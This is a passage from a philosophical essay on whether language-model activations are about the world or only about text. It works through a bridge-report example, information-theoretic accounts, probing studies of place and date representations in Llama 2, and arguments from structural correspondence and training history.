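| The report says | The unit is | Bridges | Actually open | Share open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Open" | On | 450 | 405 | 0.9 |
| "Open" | Off | 50 | 45 | 0.9 |
| "Closed" | On | 50 | 5 | 0.1 |
| "Closed" | Off | 450 | 45 | 0.1 |

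Someone who has read the report learns nothing more about the bridge from the unit. If the report reads "open", the probability that the bridge is open is 0.9 whether the unit is on or off. But someone who knows that the bridge is open can still learn about the report from the unit, because the probability that the report reads "open" is 0.99 if the unit is on and 0.5 if it is off. The statistical case that the unit is about the report is therefore stronger than the case that it is about the bridge.

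This claim weakens if the unit depends on several reports. Suppose the training documents contain three independent reports on each bridge, each right 90% of the time, and the unit follows the majority. The majority is right about

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

of the bridges, but agrees with any particular report only 91% of the time. The unit now matches the facts better than it matches any single report. It matches the majority verdict better still, but no one wrote that verdict down. If the writers copied one another, the advantage disappears, because the unit then agrees with every report and is right only 90% of the time.

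A fact can reach an activation through the prompt or through training. If the prompt includes a report that a bridge is closed, the weights only have to decode it. If the prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", it gives only the topic, and the location has to come from the weights, which the training documents shaped. A single false sentence can mislead the model if it appears in the prompt, but in training it usually matters little unless many other documents repeat it. The weights are also fixed after training, so to see how an activation depends on a learned fact, we have to compare many topics or ask how the weights would differ if people had written different documents.

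### What each account concludes

On Dretske's definition, the unit carries no information about the bridge, because 0.82 is less than 1. Decoding the report perfectly would not help. A language model's last-token activation identifies the exact prompt, so it carries the information that the report says "open". But under the Xerox principle, information passes along a chain only if every link is certain, and the link from the bridge to the report is not. Dretske could make it a channel condition that writers are careful and honest, which would be reasonable for an official register of bridges but not for text from all over the internet.

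On the graded accounts, the unit has content about both the report and the bridge. When it is on, the log ratio is +0.85 for "the report says open" and +0.71 for "the bridge is open", and the vectors of Skyrms and Isaac include both entries. Scarantino's account adds the resulting probabilities, 0.9 and 0.82. Usher's account assigns only one content, the report, because reports of "open" turn the unit on more reliably than open bridges do. A rule that selects whatever has the most mutual information with the unit also selects the report, which has 0.53 bits compared with 0.32 for the bridge. If information about the bridge can reach the unit only through the report, the data-processing inequality guarantees that the bridge never has more mutual information with the unit than the report does.

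This reasoning would also imply that human vision is about light and not about cows, since information about a cow reaches the brain only through light. The same reasoning would apply to a network trained on richer data than text. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine brain implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network would still receive only data produced by other people's encounters with the world.

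Under (S\*), a unit can carry information about more than the nearest link in the chain. Whether it carries information about the bridge depends on whether it would have been off if the bridge had been closed, given how the writer and the training process worked. If the writer looked at the bridge, they would have written "closed" had it been closed, and the unit would normally have been off. The unit's being on therefore carries information about both the report and the bridge. If the writer copied last week's notice, the report would have been the same either way, so the unit carries no information about the bridge even if the report is true. Two identical prompts can therefore produce identical activations, only one of which carries information about the world.

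For learned facts, it also matters when the model was trained. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Iwan Williams (2025) imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków after a model's training ends. If the closest possibility in which Warsaw is not the capital today involves a recent move like this, the activation that leads to "Warsaw" would still have been the same. By (S\*), the activation then carries no information about which city is the capital now, although it may carry information about which city was the capital when people wrote the training documents.

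### Decoding places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for learned facts of this kind in Llama 2, a family of open language models. They ran the names of places, people and works through the models and recorded each layer's activation for the last token of the name. They trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude, or a date, from these activations. Only the probes received coordinates and dates as training targets. The probes for the largest model (70 billion parameters) scored as follows on new names.

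| Names | What the probe predicts | Number of names | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | Location | 39,585 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | Location | 29,997 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | Location | 19,838 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | Year of death | 37,539 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | Release date | 31,321 | 0.885 |
| News headlines | Publication date | 28,389 | 0.746 |

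The probes worked even on names left out of their training data, so the activations must arrange places in a way that reflects where they are. It would mean little if the activations only determined the locations, because even an untrained network gives different names different activations, and each name's location could then be looked up in a list.

That arrangement need not be a map, because even if the activations record only which country a place is in, a probe can learn each country's coordinates and put every city at its country's centre. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one whole country left out. They measured the error for each place as the share of places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was, so random guessing would score 0.5. Leaving a country out raised the average error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probes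 tended to put the missing country in the right direction but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark regard this as weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates, which the probe learns to convert into latitude and longitude.

They also tested whether the model uses the date information in its activations. In the smallest Llama 2 model, they found a neuron whose activity rose and fell with release dates. They held its activity at different values while the model completed statements that a famous song, film or book was written in "19…". Changing this one neuron's activity could change the predicted decade for all three.

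*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) applied a more flexible method to the same data and small model. It looked for any smooth functions of the date, not just the date itself, that a linear probe could predict from the activations. It found several for a set of 29,503 songs, books and films, which suggests that release dates follow a curve through the space of activations. A probe that outputs a year therefore captures only part of how the model arranges dates.

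None of these results shows whether the activations carry information about the world or only about text. Gurnee and Tegmark cite earlier studies that recovered rough maps from text without a large language model, for example by counting how often place names occur together. One of them recovered the spatial structure of Middle-earth from *The Lord of the Rings*. Decoding a map therefore does not show that the place exists. To show that Llama's map carries information about France, we also need to know that France's geography influenced what people wrote.

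### When the model's map matches the territory

Some philosophers hold that internal states can represent external things partly through structural correspondence. The states correspond structurally to the things if they can be paired so that relations among the states preserve relations among the things. A model's activations for cities would correspond structurally to geography if they were closer together for cities that are closer together. The relations can be of any kind. For example, researchers have found a modest correspondence between activations for colour words and the similarities among the colours.

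Williams points out that structural correspondences are too common to be enough to establish content. Some might be coincidences, and a match with the world might be only a side effect of a match with the text. The system also has to exploit the correspondence. This requires later processing to be sensitive to the relations among the internal states, and the system's success to depend on how well those relations match the external ones.

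There is some evidence of sensitivity. Williams describes a study by Merullo and colleagues in which a model asked for Poland's capital added a vector to its activation, which changed the answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector when the model was about to answer "China" pushed it towards "Beijing". The method had no effect in 37% of cases, but the results suggest that the model uses a relation between countries and capitals, as well as separate states for each.

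Whether a model's success depends on matching the world is harder to settle, because the answer varies with the task. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków. "Warsaw" would be wrong if the task were to name the capital, but still right if the task were to predict what people write and most of them hadn't heard the news. Williams uses the model's training history to determine which task applies. Pretraining rewards likely continuations whether or not they are true, whereas training on human feedback can penalise an answer for being false.

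A model that only predicts text might still use real geography as an intermediate step. For example, to imitate someone who knows little geography, it might start from the true capitals and then introduce errors. Williams proposes a test that adjusts the activations to match either the real world or the statistics of words more closely, and compares how much each change improves performance. The test is possible because the two differ. For instance, "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra".

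In a 2023 study, Chen and colleagues carried out part of this test. When they pushed two models' activations away from the positions that a probe associated with cities' true coordinates, the models got worse at naming the cities' countries. But as Williams notes, they did not make the comparison with word statistics. They also scored the models' answers for truth, although neither model had been trained on human feedback.

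The best objection to this approach is that even the full test could not rule out that the activations are only about text. Even if matching real geography helps more than matching counts of which words occur together, those counts are only one feature of the text. Another feature is what careful reference books say about geography, which agrees with the world so closely that no adjustment could favour the world over it. Williams could reply that real geography explains why the reference books agree with one another. This is a good reply, but it relies on what caused the text and not just on a match in structure.

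### Can training give a state a task outside the text?

Coelho Mollo and Millière start from those causes. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (published in 2026), they argue that for a state to be about something in the world, it must carry information about that thing and have been selected for doing so. The causal chain from the thing to the state can be long. In a 2026 post on the Brains Blog, they point out that people learn about quarks and ancient cities through books, instruments and other people.

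Their main evidence for selection is the later training on people's preferences between answers. If raters prefer accurate answers, this training preserves states that help the model answer accurately. Those states would then have the function of tracking facts, and would misrepresent the facts when they led to errors. Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that this training is too marginal to make the difference between having content and lacking it, since it is not what makes these models impressive.

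Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that what makes a model impressive is a separate question from what gives its states content. Even a little training can introduce a standard of correctness that depends on the world.

In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2026) raises a more serious objection, that this selection history gets its connection with the world from the raters. Suppose raters judge answers about 1,000 bridges and are wrong about 50. For those 50, training favours the false answer, so it seems to select for the raters' approval rather than truth. This matters less if the raters check the bridges, because the facts then explain most of their approval, and a state that tracks the facts persists for that reason. If they approve whatever sounds plausible, the state persists because it helps the model sound plausible.

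Some training depends less on people's opinions. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention recent models for robots that learn from images, language and movements together. Some of these models' internal states persist because they help the robot choose actions that have the intended effect on the world.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that, in limited domains, predicting text can be enough for a model's activations to be about the world. Each situation can be described in many ways, so keeping track of the situation can be more efficient than memorising sentences. Their main example is a model trained on Othello moves, whose internal record of the board affects its predictions. But a list of moves completely determines the position on the board, whereas a report that a bridge is open can be wrong. Success at prediction cannot show whether a state tracks the text or the world if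 the two always agree, and training rewards predicting the text when they disagree.

The argument still has some force when many writers describe the same thing. If many people report independently on whether a bridge is open, a model can predict their reports better by tracking whether it is open. But if the writers share a mistaken belief about the bridge, tracking that belief predicts their reports better than tracking the bridge's actual state.

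### Do models represent only linguistic production?

Ruyant's *What do Large Language Models Represent?* answers the question using the philosophy of scientific models. Ruyant favours the view that norms of appropriate use determine what a model represents, so a map of Lisbon represents Lisbon even if someone tries to use it in Brussels. On this view, a language model represents a class of appropriate linguistic production, which its makers define through their choice of data and training. Ruyant treats a conversation with a chatbot as a fiction in which the model helps the user imagine how such a conversation would go.

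Ruyant gives three reasons for denying that models represent the world directly. The first is that many tokens are fragments of words, which do not stand for parts of things. This reason is weak, because the letters of "cow" do not stand for parts of a cow either, yet the word is about cows. The second is that the models learn from text and not from data about the world, but the same objection would apply to what people know only from books. The third is that their makers call them language models, but a name is poor evidence of what goes on inside a network.

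A better objection is that Ruyant's account concerns the whole model as a tool for its users. Norms for using a chatbot do not determine whether one of its activations has content because of what it tracks and how later layers use it. Ruyant grants that the idea of representing latent information about the world makes sense if representation is based on similarity, but not if it is based on what users or makers intend.

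The norms themselves also depend on facts about the world. Ruyant includes factual constraints among those that define appropriate text, but denies that the models are designed to meet standards of accuracy about the world. If developers train a model not to say that Sydney is Australia's capital because the claim is false, we cannot explain which answers are appropriate without mentioning Australia. If Australia moved its capital to Sydney, the appropriate answer would change even before anyone wrote about the move.
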